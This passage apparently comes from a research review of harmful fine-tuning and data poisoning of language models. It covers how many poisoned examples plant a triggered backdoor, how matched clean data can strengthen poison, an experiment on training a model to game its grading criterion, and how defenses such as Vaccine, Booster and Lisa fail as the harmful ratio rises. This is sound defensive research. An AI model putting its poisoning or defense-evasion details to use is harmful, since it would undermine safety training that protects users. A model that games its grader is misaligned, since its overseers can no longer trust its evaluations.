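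The clearest thresholds are for a harmless backdoor that makes GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. In sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the backdoor's success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Those numbers do not carry over to harmful compliance. For the same backdoor, raising the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed in the 1,000-example set from 90 to 20, a larger effect than that of a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data.

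Three differences from a standard sweep limit how far these results apply to it. The harmful behavior depends on a trigger, whereas a standard sweep tests plain harmful questions. Every poisoned example comes with a matching refusal, but a standard training set contains no refusals. Training also lasts one epoch, so the number of exposures to harmful examples equals the number of harmful examples.

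The short training may explain why extra clean data made a difference in *Booster* but hardly any in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. With a batch size of 32, the 50 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 fall into about 25 of the 31 batches. In a set of 100,000, almost every poisoned example has a batch to itself, so about 50 steps include one. Further dilution can barely raise that number, because it already nearly equals the number of exposures. In *Booster*, a batch holds one or two harmful examples on average, so a larger set still spreads them over more steps. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and neither group tested it.

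Souly and colleagues found direct evidence that crowding poisoned examples together makes each one less effective. They continued the pre-training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and inserted examples that switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied how often a batch contained poison (every step, every second step or every fifth) and the share of each poisoned batch that was poison (10, 25 or 50 percent). For the same number of poisoned examples seen, the frequency hardly mattered. But at higher densities within a batch, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. They suggest that learning it takes a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, but leave this for further work.

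Clean data can weaken the attack, though, if it comes after the poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples and matching refusals at the start of fine-tuning and the ordinary instructions afterward, the attack success rate eventually fell to nearly zero. In a shuffled set, poisoned examples appear throughout training, so the model never trains on clean data alone for long enough to forget them.

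### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data makes the poison much stronger. The poison's effect in those cases therefore depends on more than the number of poisoned examples.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output does not display it. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers in prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. Its replies contained only numbers. They fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these examples for ten epochs and asked it everyday questions, and it never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 number lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for other users or with no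 name, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72.0 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

More training was not the cause, because training on only the 5,000 poisoned examples for as many steps as were used for the large mixture still gave 0 percent, and training on 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean data gave at most 4.0 percent.

Clarke and colleagues also varied the poisoned share while keeping the set size at 30,000 examples. The rate of German answers was 0 percent with no poisoned examples, peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the set was poisoned, and fell back to 0 percent when all of it was. A separate set of runs showed the same rise and fall, but the rate at 30 percent was only 36.7 percent and the peak came at 35 percent, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

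A curve like this contradicts the assumption behind most sweeps that the largest harmful ratio is the strongest attack. A tester who examined the poisoned examples on their own would have judged them harmless.

The effect extends beyond hidden signals and harmless traits. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criterion used to grade its work. Each example included an instruction to do so. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to keep the behavior from spreading to situations without the instruction. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks, given an ordinary instruction to be helpful. Clarke and colleagues then asked the trained models general questions and had a language model judge whether the answers were misaligned.

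After training on poisoned examples only, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time under the inoculation instruction, not far above the untrained model's 4.3 percent. With 20 percent of the set poisoned, the figure was 15.7 percent. Under the ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5 percent. Every training set had 970 examples, so every run had the same number of steps. The effect is modest, and these rates come from the point in each run when misalignment was highest.

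#### Why dilution can help

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so these examples don't show which of the two goes with the trait. Training favors the explanation that requires the smaller change to the model, and since the task is a much more prominent feature than a name, the trait becomes attached to the task. An everyday question that mentions Michael involves no number list, so the trait does not appear. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the name.

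With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears on a prompt with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. The number q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The paper illustrates this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

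The formula also produces the peak at intermediate shares. If N is fixed, each clean example replaces a poisoned one, and L is large only when both fractions in the denominator are small. With q = 1, L peaks when about half the examples are poisoned. A lower q moves the peak to a smaller poisoned share, which would fit the observed 30 to 35 percent.

Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out the optimizer and the batch size. It also cannot explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without clean data. For example, Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, began to learn the German backdoor when trained on about 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

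#### Conditions for the effect

The poisoned examples must have a trigger that is absent from the clean ones. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the rate of German answers fell to 0 percent in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90 percent.

The clean data must also resemble the poisoned data. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German rate to 0 percent. In the misalignment experiment, using general instructions as clean data gave 9.7 percent. Using GSM8K math problems gave 6.0 percent, no more than the poisoned examples alone.

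Poisoning also requires a minimum number of examples. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B did not learn to answer in German from 400 poisoned examples, but with 500 it answered in German an average of 18.0 percent of the time at the end of training. Near this minimum, a large amount of clean data lowered the rate. With 500 poisoned examples, two runs with 25,000 clean examples peaked at 10 and 24 percent, and two with 200,000 peaked at 0 and 2 percent.

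The results near the minimum also show that spreading poisoned examples over more steps does not always help the attack. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 produced no German answers in any run, although smaller batches mean more steps and fewer poisoned examples sharing a batch. Batches of 256, which held more than one poisoned example on average, produced some in every run. With 1,500 poisoned examples, however, the backdoor survived even when a batch held only about half a poisoned example on average. How many poisoned examples a batch should hold evidently depends on the behavior and on the total number of poisoned examples, so no single figure for harmful examples per batch works as a general dose.

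Clarke and colleagues did not test a standard harmful-ratio sweep, and there are good reasons to expect that one would not show this strengthening. A mixture of BeaverTails and SST-2 contains no trigger, and an SST-2 movie review is not a harmless counterpart of a BeaverTails question about theft, so q in the formula is close to zero. The long sweep in *Lisa* is flat from p = 0.1 to p = 1, with no sign of a peak.

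The matching refusals that Souly and colleagues used may be one reason why a few dozen poisoned examples were enough. These refusals respond to harmful questions that, unlike the poisoned ones, lack the trigger, and Clarke and colleagues found in their experiments that this kind of contrast made backdoors stronger.

### Which dose fits which case

When harmful questions are mixed with an unrelated benign task, as is usual, the evidence suggests that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share. Repeating an example can apparently substitute for adding more, so the better measure is the total number of exposures. In the best test, Clarke and colleagues compared one pass over 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean examples with ten passes over a tenth of that data, which kept the exposures and the number of steps practically the same. The results were similar, with 84.0 percent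 German answers for the single pass and 72.0 and 76.7 percent for two sets of ten-pass runs. The test used a triggered backdoor, so the result may not carry over exactly to ordinary harmful fine-tuning.

When a run stops while harmfulness is still rising, as in *Booster*, the result depends on the number of training steps as well as the number of exposures to harmful examples. A provider who padded an upload with unrelated data and kept the number of epochs fixed would add steps, and so would probably make the model more harmful. Once harmfulness has levelled off, neither the number of harmful examples nor their share makes much difference.

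The share matters when benign and harmful examples give opposite answers to the same kind of question and no trigger separates them. The correct financial advice in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments probably worked this way. Clarke and colleagues cite a similar finding from earlier work on subliminal learning without a trigger, where the trait nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model.

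In an example with harmful questions, Ham and colleagues aligned a model on 1,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 user examples, half of them harmful, which gave a harmful score of 79.8. When they instead trained the base model on both sets together, the score was 15.7. Both runs used 500 harmful examples, but in the second the model learned from the safety examples and the harmful ones at the same time.

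A simple change to the standard sweep would isolate the effect of the share. If the batch size grows in proportion to the set size, an experimenter can add benign examples without changing the number of harmful examples, how often each is seen, the number of steps or the average number of harmful examples per batch. For instance, with 100 harmful examples and 20 epochs, a set of 1,000 with a batch size of 10 and a set of 4,000 with a batch size of 40 both take 2,000 steps and average one harmful example per batch. If the harmful score were lower with the larger set, the share would matter in its own right. *Booster*, *Lisa* and *Antidote* vary the set size without adjusting the batch size in this way, so their tables cannot show whether it does.

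## When is a difference between two curves large enough to trust?

In a table with one training run per cell, a gap of five to ten points between two harmful scores may be due to chance, at least near the middle of the scale. The test prompts are only a sample, and retraining with a different random seed would change the score. Larger gaps can also mislead if the classifier treats the two models' answers differently, or if the gap is averaged over ratios that favor one of the models.

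### What the classifier counts

The usual classifier comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It judges a question and its answer together, against 14 categories of harm such as privacy violation or self-harm. In the labels it was trained on, an answer is safe if it poses no risk in any category, so a model can get a safe label without refusing. Entesari and Fazlyab apply a threshold of 0.4 to the highest category probability.

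This yes-or-no count does not measure how severe or useful an answer is. One test question in *Booster* is how deep to bury a body so that a cadaver dog cannot find it. The undefended model gave depths in inches, while the model with the Vaccine defense gave a depth for burying a Labrador, apparently confusing the dog with the body. Each response adds one harmful answer to its model's score.

Some papers measure harm on finer scales. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues), a sibling of the BeaverTails data set, sorts harm into three levels of severity. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for comparing defenses, averages a language model's ratings from 1 to 5. It also reports the share of answers that contain no refusal keyword. This measure is cruder because it counts a harmless answer without such a keyword as a successful attack.

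Entesari and Fazlyab keep the classifier but add quantile scores, which describe the whole range of its probabilities. If the 90th-percentile score (q90) is 0.74, the classifier gave a tenth of the answers a harm probability of at least about 0.74. These are their figures for Qwen-3.5-4B:

| | HS | q50 | q75 | q90 | q95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's model | 43.0 | 0.365 | 0.531 | 0.707 | 0.824 |
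| After the alignment stage | 35.0 | 0.296 | 0.504 | 0.738 | 0.867 |
| After plain fine-tuning on SST-2, p = 0.5 | 54.6 | 0.446 | 0.705 | 0.890 | 0.947 |

The alignment stage made the model safer by the harmful score, but it made the worst answers slightly worse by q90 and q95. A threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.4 would therefore have reversed the result. The threshold also changes the size of a gap. At 0.53, the developer's model would score 25 and the fine-tuned one roughly 42 (by interpolation between its quantiles), so the gap would grow from 12 points to about 17.

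Quantile scores are based on a classifier's confidence that an answer is harmful, not on how harmful it is, so a mildly harmful answer can score high if it is easy to recognize. High quantiles can also be too close to the maximum of 1 to show differences between defenses. This happened for every defense on Llama-3.1-8B, so Entesari and Fazlyab report the median for that model instead.

### When the classifier is wrong

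*GuardTrace VL* (2026) reports an accuracy of 82.5 percent for the BeaverTails classifier on one set of BeaverTails material, and an average of 77 percent over four sets. Suppose the classifier flags a share a of harmless answers and misses a share m of harmful ones. With harmful scores written as shares from 0 to 1,

measured HS = a + (1 − a − m) × true HS.

If the classifier's false-positive rate a and miss rate m are the same for both models, its errors shrink the gap between them but don't change their order. With both rates at 0.175, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.5. The false-positive rate must sometimes be lower than that, because at 0.175 the measured score could never fall below 17.5, and *Booster* reports scores near 1. This is presumably because plain refusals are much easier to classify than the average answer.

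Two curves can appear in the wrong order when the harm classifier's error rates differ between the two models. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, after which it often answered harmful questions with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, flagged many of these letters as unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone commit a crime. The measured harm rate was 48.7 percent for the most accurate fine-tuned version, compared with 27.0 percent for the original model.

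SST-2 and AG News also train a model to answer with a bare label, so sweeps on them could have the same fault. The risk is greatest at p = 0, where the training data contain no full-length answers to harmful questions. The clean score of 1.3 in *Booster* suggests that the BeaverTails classifier did not make this mistake there, but a high clean score elsewhere is a reason to read the actual answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, because incoherent answers tend to have high perplexity.

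The choice of classifier also matters. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu gave several models the same moderation task. Among the general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of benign items and missed 8 percent of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 percent of benign items and missed 54 percent of harmful ones. The dedicated moderation models raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harm outside the categories they were built for.

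Even with the same classifier, the result can depend on the prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and found it safer than the original model on the harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench, but less safe on a set drawn from BeaverTails.

### Error from the sample of prompts

With M prompts and a harmful score written as a share h, the 95 percent interval is approximately

h ± 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/M).

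For a harmful score near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.7 points with the 700 prompts that Entesari and Fazlyab use, and ±3.1 points with the 1,000 used in *Booster* and *Antidote*. The interval is narrower for scores near 0% or 100%. For example, *Booster* reports a harmful score of 8.3% for its defense at a harmful-data ratio of 0.1, with an interval of ±1.7 points.

The difference between two models' scores includes the sampling error of both. If each model were tested on its own random set of 1,000 prompts and both scored about 50, the interval for the difference would be ±4.4 points, or ±5.2 with 700 prompts each.

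Both models usually answer the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise because only the prompts on which they differ contribute to the gap. Suppose that, out of 1,000 shared prompts, the first model alone gives a harmful answer to 65 and the second alone to 35. The first model then scores three points higher, with an interval of about ±2 points, so the difference is probably real for these two models. If the counts are 215 and 185, the gap is the same but the interval is about ±3.9 points. Published sweep tables give only the totals, so a reader cannot tell which case applies. Releasing the label for each prompt would solve this with almost no effort.

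One answer per prompt also gives little information about the worst prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined how often models switch between refusing and complying when the same prompt is repeated. The average flip rate was 7.8 percent at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness in word choice, and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. Many flips cancel in the total, so HS may hardly change, but an attacker who can repeat a prompt needs only one harmful answer. If a prompt produces a harmful answer one time in ten, the chance of getting at least one in ten tries is 65 percent.

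Task accuracy has sampling error too. Entesari and Fazlyab measure it on 200 questions per task. At their GSM8K accuracy of 63 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval is almost ±7 points, so a defense could lower accuracy by several points without a detectable difference in the table.

### Error from the training run

Testing on more prompts does not remove the randomness in training, which comes from sources such as the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of their open models five times on the same harmless data with different seeds. The range across seeds was widest for a version of Llama-3.2-1B, which complied with 73 to 82 percent of harmful requests. All five fine-tuned models answered the same 440 prompts, so the choice of prompts cannot explain the range, although some of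 it came from randomness in generating the answers.

Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost. The tables in *Booster* and *Antidote* give a single value per cell with no spread. Entesari and Fazlyab ran three seeds, and their standard deviations for HS are mostly between one and five points. Antibody, a defense that acts in both the alignment and fine-tuning stages, has the largest, at 12.7 points on Qwen-3.5-9B with GSM8K.

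If the standard deviation between seeds is s, the 95 percent interval for the gap between two single runs is about ±2.8s, or ±5.5 points for s = 2 and ±11 for s = 4. These values of s come from one set of experiments, so they are only a guide to the noise in other papers.

By this measure, the defense in *Booster* clearly works at p = 0.1, where it lowers the harmful score by 25.4 points. Smaller gaps are less certain. *Antidote* ranks its own defense ahead of Lisa, with an average harmful score of 60.9 over five ratios compared with Lisa's 63.8. If each run varied by four points, the interval for the 2.9-point gap would be about ±5 points. At p = 0.5 the gap is 7.6 points. This exceeds the error from the prompts but could still be within the error from the seeds.

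*Booster* also appears to repeat two measurements by accident. Its defense scores 8.3 in the main table at the default settings, but 4.0 in another table where the settings appear the same. Plain fine-tuning scores 33.7 in the main table and 31.8 in a test that turns the defense off by setting a parameter to zero. The 4.3-point difference between the defense's scores is too large to be sampling error from 1,000 prompts, so it must come from variation between training runs or an unreported setting.

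Three seeds are much better than one, but they still leave wide intervals. At p = 0.5 on SST-2, Entesari and Fazlyab report 54.6 ± 4.2 for plain fine-tuning of Qwen-3.5-4B and 48.9 ± 5.1 for Lisa. The ± values are standard deviations, which readers can mistake for confidence intervals. With three runs per method, the 95 percent interval for the 5.7-point gap is about ±10.6, which is too wide to tell whether Lisa helped. Entesari and Fazlyab's own method scored 34.0 ± 3.2, which is 20.6 points below plain fine-tuning, and that gap is much larger than its interval of about ±8.5.

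Entesari and Fazlyab vary the seed only for fine-tuning, so the spread leaves out randomness in the alignment stage, which is the stage that defenses such as Vaccine and Booster modify. A favorable alignment run would benefit all three fine-tuning runs that start from it.

A seeding error can also systematically favor a defense. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks while training the safeguard. After the first release, its developers found that a software library had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented data in orders already used in training. With new orders, robustness over 500 attack steps remained consistent in nearly all cases, but at 1,000 steps it varied with the order.

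### High floors

A defense can keep a curve flat at a dangerous level. The floor, the harmful score after fine-tuning at p = 0, was already 52.3 for the undefended model in *Antidote*. Entesari and Fazlyab, who have no run at p = 0, use the aligned model's score before fine-tuning as their reference. On two of their three models, the alignment stage had raised the harmful score:

| | Developer's model | After plain alignment | After Antibody's alignment | Plain alignment, then fine-tuning on SST-2, p = 0.5 |
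|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0 | 35.0 | 20.4 | 54.6 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4 | 54.6 | 22.4 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 | 78.6 | 42.6 | 91.0 |

Their method kept Llama at 77.6 after this fine-tuning. They correctly describe this as leaving the aligned model's safety essentially intact, but the classifier still flagged more than three quarters of its answers, and the developer's original model was 22 points better. Being no worse than the aligned model is a useful standard only if the aligned model is safe.

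One possible reason safety training would make a model less safe is the training data. Entesari and Fazlyab align their models on 5,000 BeaverTails pairs labeled safe, and many of those answers may be harmless replies instead of refusals. A model that already refuses could learn from them to answer, even when a prompt has no harmless answer.

Some of the labels are also probably wrong. In the version of BeaverTails that they use, one annotator labeled each pair. In a larger version with several labels per pair, annotators agreed 82 percent of the time. If annotators err independently and equally often in both directions, each is wrong about 10 percent of the time, and roughly one in seven pairs labeled safe is harmful. This crude estimate ignores the quality checks that Ji and colleagues describe, but if it is roughly right, the safety data had a harmful ratio as high as those in many attacks.

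The style of the answers could also matter. The BeaverTails answers come from Alpaca-7B, an older and weaker model. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to ordinary questions damaged safety far less than fine-tuning it on the data sets' original answers. The learning rate for alignment was also 50 times the rate for the user's data, which may have helped overwrite the developer's safety training.

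The safe pairs cannot be the whole explanation, because Antibody's alignment stage used the same 5,000 pairs and lowered the score on all three models, to 42.6 for Llama. That stage had a different training objective and ran for 20 epochs instead of 3, so the comparison does not show which change helped. None of these explanations accounts for why plain alignment lowered the score of Qwen-3.5-4B but raised the scores of the other two models.

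### Measuring the rise

One way to compare curves with different floors is to express each score as a share of the possible rise:

normalized rise = (HS(p) − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The result is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling, the level where the score stops rising. The earlier comparison of how much of the rise had happened by p = 0.05 used the same formula, with the score at the highest tested ratio in place of the ceiling.

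Using the last score as a substitute for the ceiling works for *Antidote*, where the undefended curve is nearly flat by the end, but works badly for *Booster*, where the curve is still climbing at p = 0.2. With *Booster*'s last score of 61.7 as the ceiling, the normalized rise for plain fine-tuning at p = 0.1 is 0.54. But the same model reached 75.3 with a larger training set, and using that score as the ceiling lowers the normalized rise to 0.44.

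Normalizing by a narrow range also magnifies noise. For Llama-3.1-8B in the table above, the HS of the aligned model and that of the model after plain fine-tuning differ by only 12.4 points, so an error of three points in HS would move the normalized rise by about a quarter of the scale.

The formula deliberately removes the floor, which can mislead readers. A defense that starts at 60 and stays there has a normalized rise of zero, as does one that stays at 2. The normalized rise indicates how well a defense resists harmful examples, but a reader also needs the floor to judge whether the model is safe.

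### Averages depend on the grid

Many sweep tables end with an "Average" column that weights every tested ratio equally. In *Booster*, the average is 33.6 for plain fine-tuning and 10.9 for the defense, a benefit of 22.6 points. Excluding the clean run, where both models are safe, raises these averages to 41.7 and 13.2, and the benefit to 28.5 points. Across the remaining ratios, the benefit ranges from 17.1 points at p = 0.05 to 36.2 at p = 0.2.

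The choice of ratios can change which method looks better. In *Antidote*, RepNoise has a lower average harmful score than plain fine-tuning, 72.3 compared with 73.5. Its whole advantage comes from the clean run, where it scores 42.4 and plain fine-tuning scores 52.3. Over the four runs that contain harmful data, RepNoise averages 79.8 and plain fine-tuning 78.8, so the overall average would mislead a provider worried about harmful uploads.

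Averaging the scores across ratios makes sense if the weights reflect how often a provider expects to encounter each ratio. Nobody chose the usual grids on that basis, so the individual scores are more useful.

### What a readable sweep reports

A sweep needs a run at p = 0 to establish the floor, and the aligned model's score before any fine-tuning to show how much damage the harmless data did. It also needs several points below p = 0.05, because in some setups most of the rise in undefended models' scores occurs there. A run at p = 1 helps locate the ceiling. If the score is still rising with more steps or a larger dataset, the table should include this caveat, since the score at p = 1 is then only the highest for that training budget.

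Papers should report each ratio with the number of harmful examples, the number of exposures, the set size, the batch size and the number of epochs. These details matter more because papers share so few conditions. Hossain and colleagues found that over 60 percent of 24 recent defenses had been tested on a combination of data sets that no other defense used.

Papers should report a harmful score and a fine-tuning accuracy for every point, both from at least three seeds, and state whether the ± is a standard deviation or a confidence interval. For alignment-stage defenses, the alignment stage should be repeated with different seeds too. Publishing the label for each prompt would let readers make the paired comparison, and publishing a sample of the answers would let them spot single letters or other nonsense that the classifier has flagged as harmful.

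None of this takes long at the scale of the usual experiments. One fine-tuning run in *Booster* took about 0.1 hours, so eight ratios with three seeds would take 2.4 hours per defense. Repeating Booster's alignment stage three times would add 5.6 hours, and scoring the answers would add more time.

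## At what harmful ratios do hardened and regularized models fail?

The same defense fails at different ratios in different published sweeps. Vaccine was losing its advantage by p = 0.2 in its first tests, but in later tests it had no advantage at p = 0.05. Booster removed more than half of the harmful answers at p = 0.2 in its developers' experiments, but another group, using a newer model, found no benefit at any ratio. Lisa has the most consistent record, having lowered the harmful score in every published comparison covered here that included harmful data, up to p = 1, though often by only a few points.

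Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise harden the model by changing the alignment stage so that later harmful training has less effect, without changing the user's training. Lisa and DeepAlign regularize the user's training by adding a restraint to it.

### Hardening the model in advance

Vaccine disturbs the model's embeddings during alignment to prepare it for the drift that harmful fine-tuning causes. Each alignment step has two passes. The first finds the change to the embeddings that would raise the alignment loss fastest. The second applies that change and updates the weights so that the model gives the safe answer anyway. In symbols, Vaccine solves

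min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w, ε) ],

where w is the weights, ε is the disturbance across all layers, ρ is its maximum size, and L is the alignment loss with the disturbance in place. For layer l, the worst disturbance is approximately ρ × g_l / ‖g‖, where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's embedding and g combines the gradients of all layers.

The direction of the disturbance matters. When Huang and colleagues used random noise, one setting gave a harmful score of 56.0 and cut task accuracy to 73.8 percent. A directed disturbance gave a harmful score of 49.0 and a task accuracy of 93.6 percent.

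In the original sweep, with N = 1,000, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by 6.2 points at p = 0, 9.8 points at p = 0.05 and 3.4 points at p = 0.2. Its harmful score at p = 0.2 was 56.6. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit shrinks as the ratio grows. They tested on 500 prompts, so the 3.4-point gap is within sampling error if the two models' errors are independent.

RepNoise also uses harmful examples during alignment. It adds a penalty that pushes the embeddings of harmful text toward random Gaussian noise, so that later training has less information for rebuilding harmful answers. Huang and colleagues object in *Booster* that fine-tuning can still reshape those embeddings.

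Booster targets the speed of harmful learning. Let f(w) be the loss on safe answers and h(w) the loss on harmful ones. The alignment stage minimizes

f(w) + λ × [ h(w) − h(w − α × ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ].

The second h is the harmful loss after one simulated training step of length α on harmful data, so the bracket measures how much that step would lower the loss. The weight λ controls how strongly Booster penalizes this drop. Each update needs three gradients: one on safe data, one on harmful data, and one on the same harmful data after the simulated step. An exact update would also need second derivatives, which Booster leaves out to save computation.

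Booster penalizes the drop in harmful loss rather than its level. During plain alignment, the harmful loss rose from 1.58 to 3.92, but with Booster it rose only to 1.74. One plausible reason is that a low loss has less room to fall, so keeping it low is an easy way to satisfy the penalty.

Huang and colleagues compared four defenses on Llama-2-7B with SST-2, and these are the harmful scores:

| | p = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
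|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 |

At a harmful ratio of p = 0.05, Booster removed 78 percent of the harmful answers that plain fine-tuning produced, and at p = 0.2 it removed 59 percent. Over the same range, Vaccine's reduction fell much faster, from 45 to 11 percent. RepNoise never removed more than about 10 percent. Lisa removed 30 to 37 percent at all four ratios, so it was the only defense whose relative protection did not depend much on p.

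Booster loses its protection gradually, since its harmful score rises but stays well below that of the undefended model. Vaccine comes close to collapse, the point at which the defended and undefended models have the same score. A provider might still want a defense that leaves a quarter of the answers harmful if the alternative is 62 percent, but gains nothing from one that has collapsed.

On GSM8K, the order of the best two changes. Lisa's harmful score rose from 4.9 at p = 0.05 to 14.9 at p = 0.2, and Booster's from 7.7 to 17.3. Lisa's average accuracy was only 12.0 percent, though, compared with 18.1 for Booster and 15.6 for plain fine-tuning. (The score of 14.8 that *Booster* gives for plain fine-tuning on GSM8K in its comparison of tasks, supposedly at p = 0.1, appears in this sweep at p = 0.05. The sweep's own figure for p = 0.1 is 23.2.)

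### Restraining the user's training

By default, Lisa's alternating phases last 100 steps on safe answers and 900 steps on the user's data. Its penalty on moving the weights is called a proximal term:

(ρ/2) × ‖w − w_prev‖²,

where w_prev is the weights at the end of the previous phase. (This ρ is unrelated to the one in Vaccine.)

In *Lisa*, the proximal term accounts for most of the reduction in harmful score. Alternating between the two data sets without the term lowered the average score over five ratios from 48.3 to 46.1. Using the term without safe data lowered the average to 32.5, and the score rose only from 31.4 at p = 0 to 34.1 at p = 0.3, but task accuracy fell from 95.3 to 87.0 percent. Huang and colleagues explain that without the safe data, the term holds the model close to its starting point, where it has not learned the task. Combining the term with alternation restored accuracy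 to 94.8 percent but raised the average harmful score from 32.5 to 39.6.

The original sweep used N = 5,000, and an appendix extends it to a training set made up entirely of harmful examples:

| | p = 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.6 | 51.6 | 53.6 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Vaccine | 26.6 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 51.4 | 52.5 | 52.6 | 53.4 |
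| Lisa | 34.9 | 40.2 | 43.6 | 44.4 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 44.1 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that Vaccine cannot resist the attack at a high harmful ratio such as p = 1. Their table supports a stronger conclusion, because Vaccine was already no better than plain fine-tuning at p = 0.1. In the main sweep, it was barely better at p = 0.05, scoring 48.5 against 49.1 for plain fine-tuning. Lisa's score rises by about five points between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, then levels off about eight points below the undefended model's, so Lisa still provides partial protection at high ratios.

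DeepAlign constrains the model's output instead of its weights. During fine-tuning, it keeps the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens (words or pieces of words) close to those of the aligned model, because the opening words usually determine whether the answer becomes a refusal. A model that still begins with "I cannot" is unlikely to go on to give instructions.

*Safety Anchor*, which presents a competing defense, reports the sweeps of DeepAlign. As p rose from 0.05 to 0.3, DeepAlign's harmful score rose from 21.5 to 33.3 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.8 to 33.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. The undefended scores were between 66 and 75, so DeepAlign removed more than half of the harmful answers in every case. However, its scores rose faster than the undefended ones and had not leveled off at p = 0.3. On Gemma-1.1-7B, its scores showed no clear trend, and the lowest, 24.1, came at the highest ratio.

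The developers of the competing defense argue that DeepAlign hurts classification tasks, where the answer is only about one token long and the restraint therefore covers all of it. The measured loss on SST-2 was small, from 94.6 percent accuracy with plain fine-tuning to 93.1 percent with DeepAlign. On GSM8K, DeepAlign was more accurate than plain fine-tuning, at 88.0 percent compared with 82.8 percent. The largest loss came on the open-ended questions of AlpacaEval, where its rating fell from 43.9 to 33.6, but the test had only 105 questions.

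Entesari and Fazlyab propose a stricter restraint. Their method tracks how much the loss on each of a set of safe answers has risen since alignment, and aims to let no more than 5 percent of these losses rise by more than a set threshold. It corrects an update only when the update would break this rule, and makes the smallest correction that prevents it. On Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2, the harmful score rose only from 31.1 at p = 0.05 to 34.0 at p = 0.5, close to the aligned model's 35.0. But the method can evidently prevent much of the useful learning as well, since on GSM8K at p = 0.5 it reached only 26.7 percent accuracy, compared with 63.3 for plain fine-tuning.

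### Why hardening delays harm

After a hardened alignment stage, the user fine-tunes the model with ordinary gradient descent, which does nothing to counter the harmful examples. Giving the harmful answers still lowers the training loss, so the model keeps moving toward them until it has learned them or training stops. Booster's penalty limits only what the aligned model would learn from one simulated step, not what it learns over 2,000 real steps. After many real steps, the weights are at a point where the alignment stage never measured the penalty.

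If hardening mainly slows the attack down, then a larger attack should bring a hardened model to the same harmful score that an undefended one reaches sooner. The set-size experiment in *Booster*, with p fixed at 0.1, shows this pattern:

| | N = 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.6 | 33.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| Vaccine | 4.5 | 28.3 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
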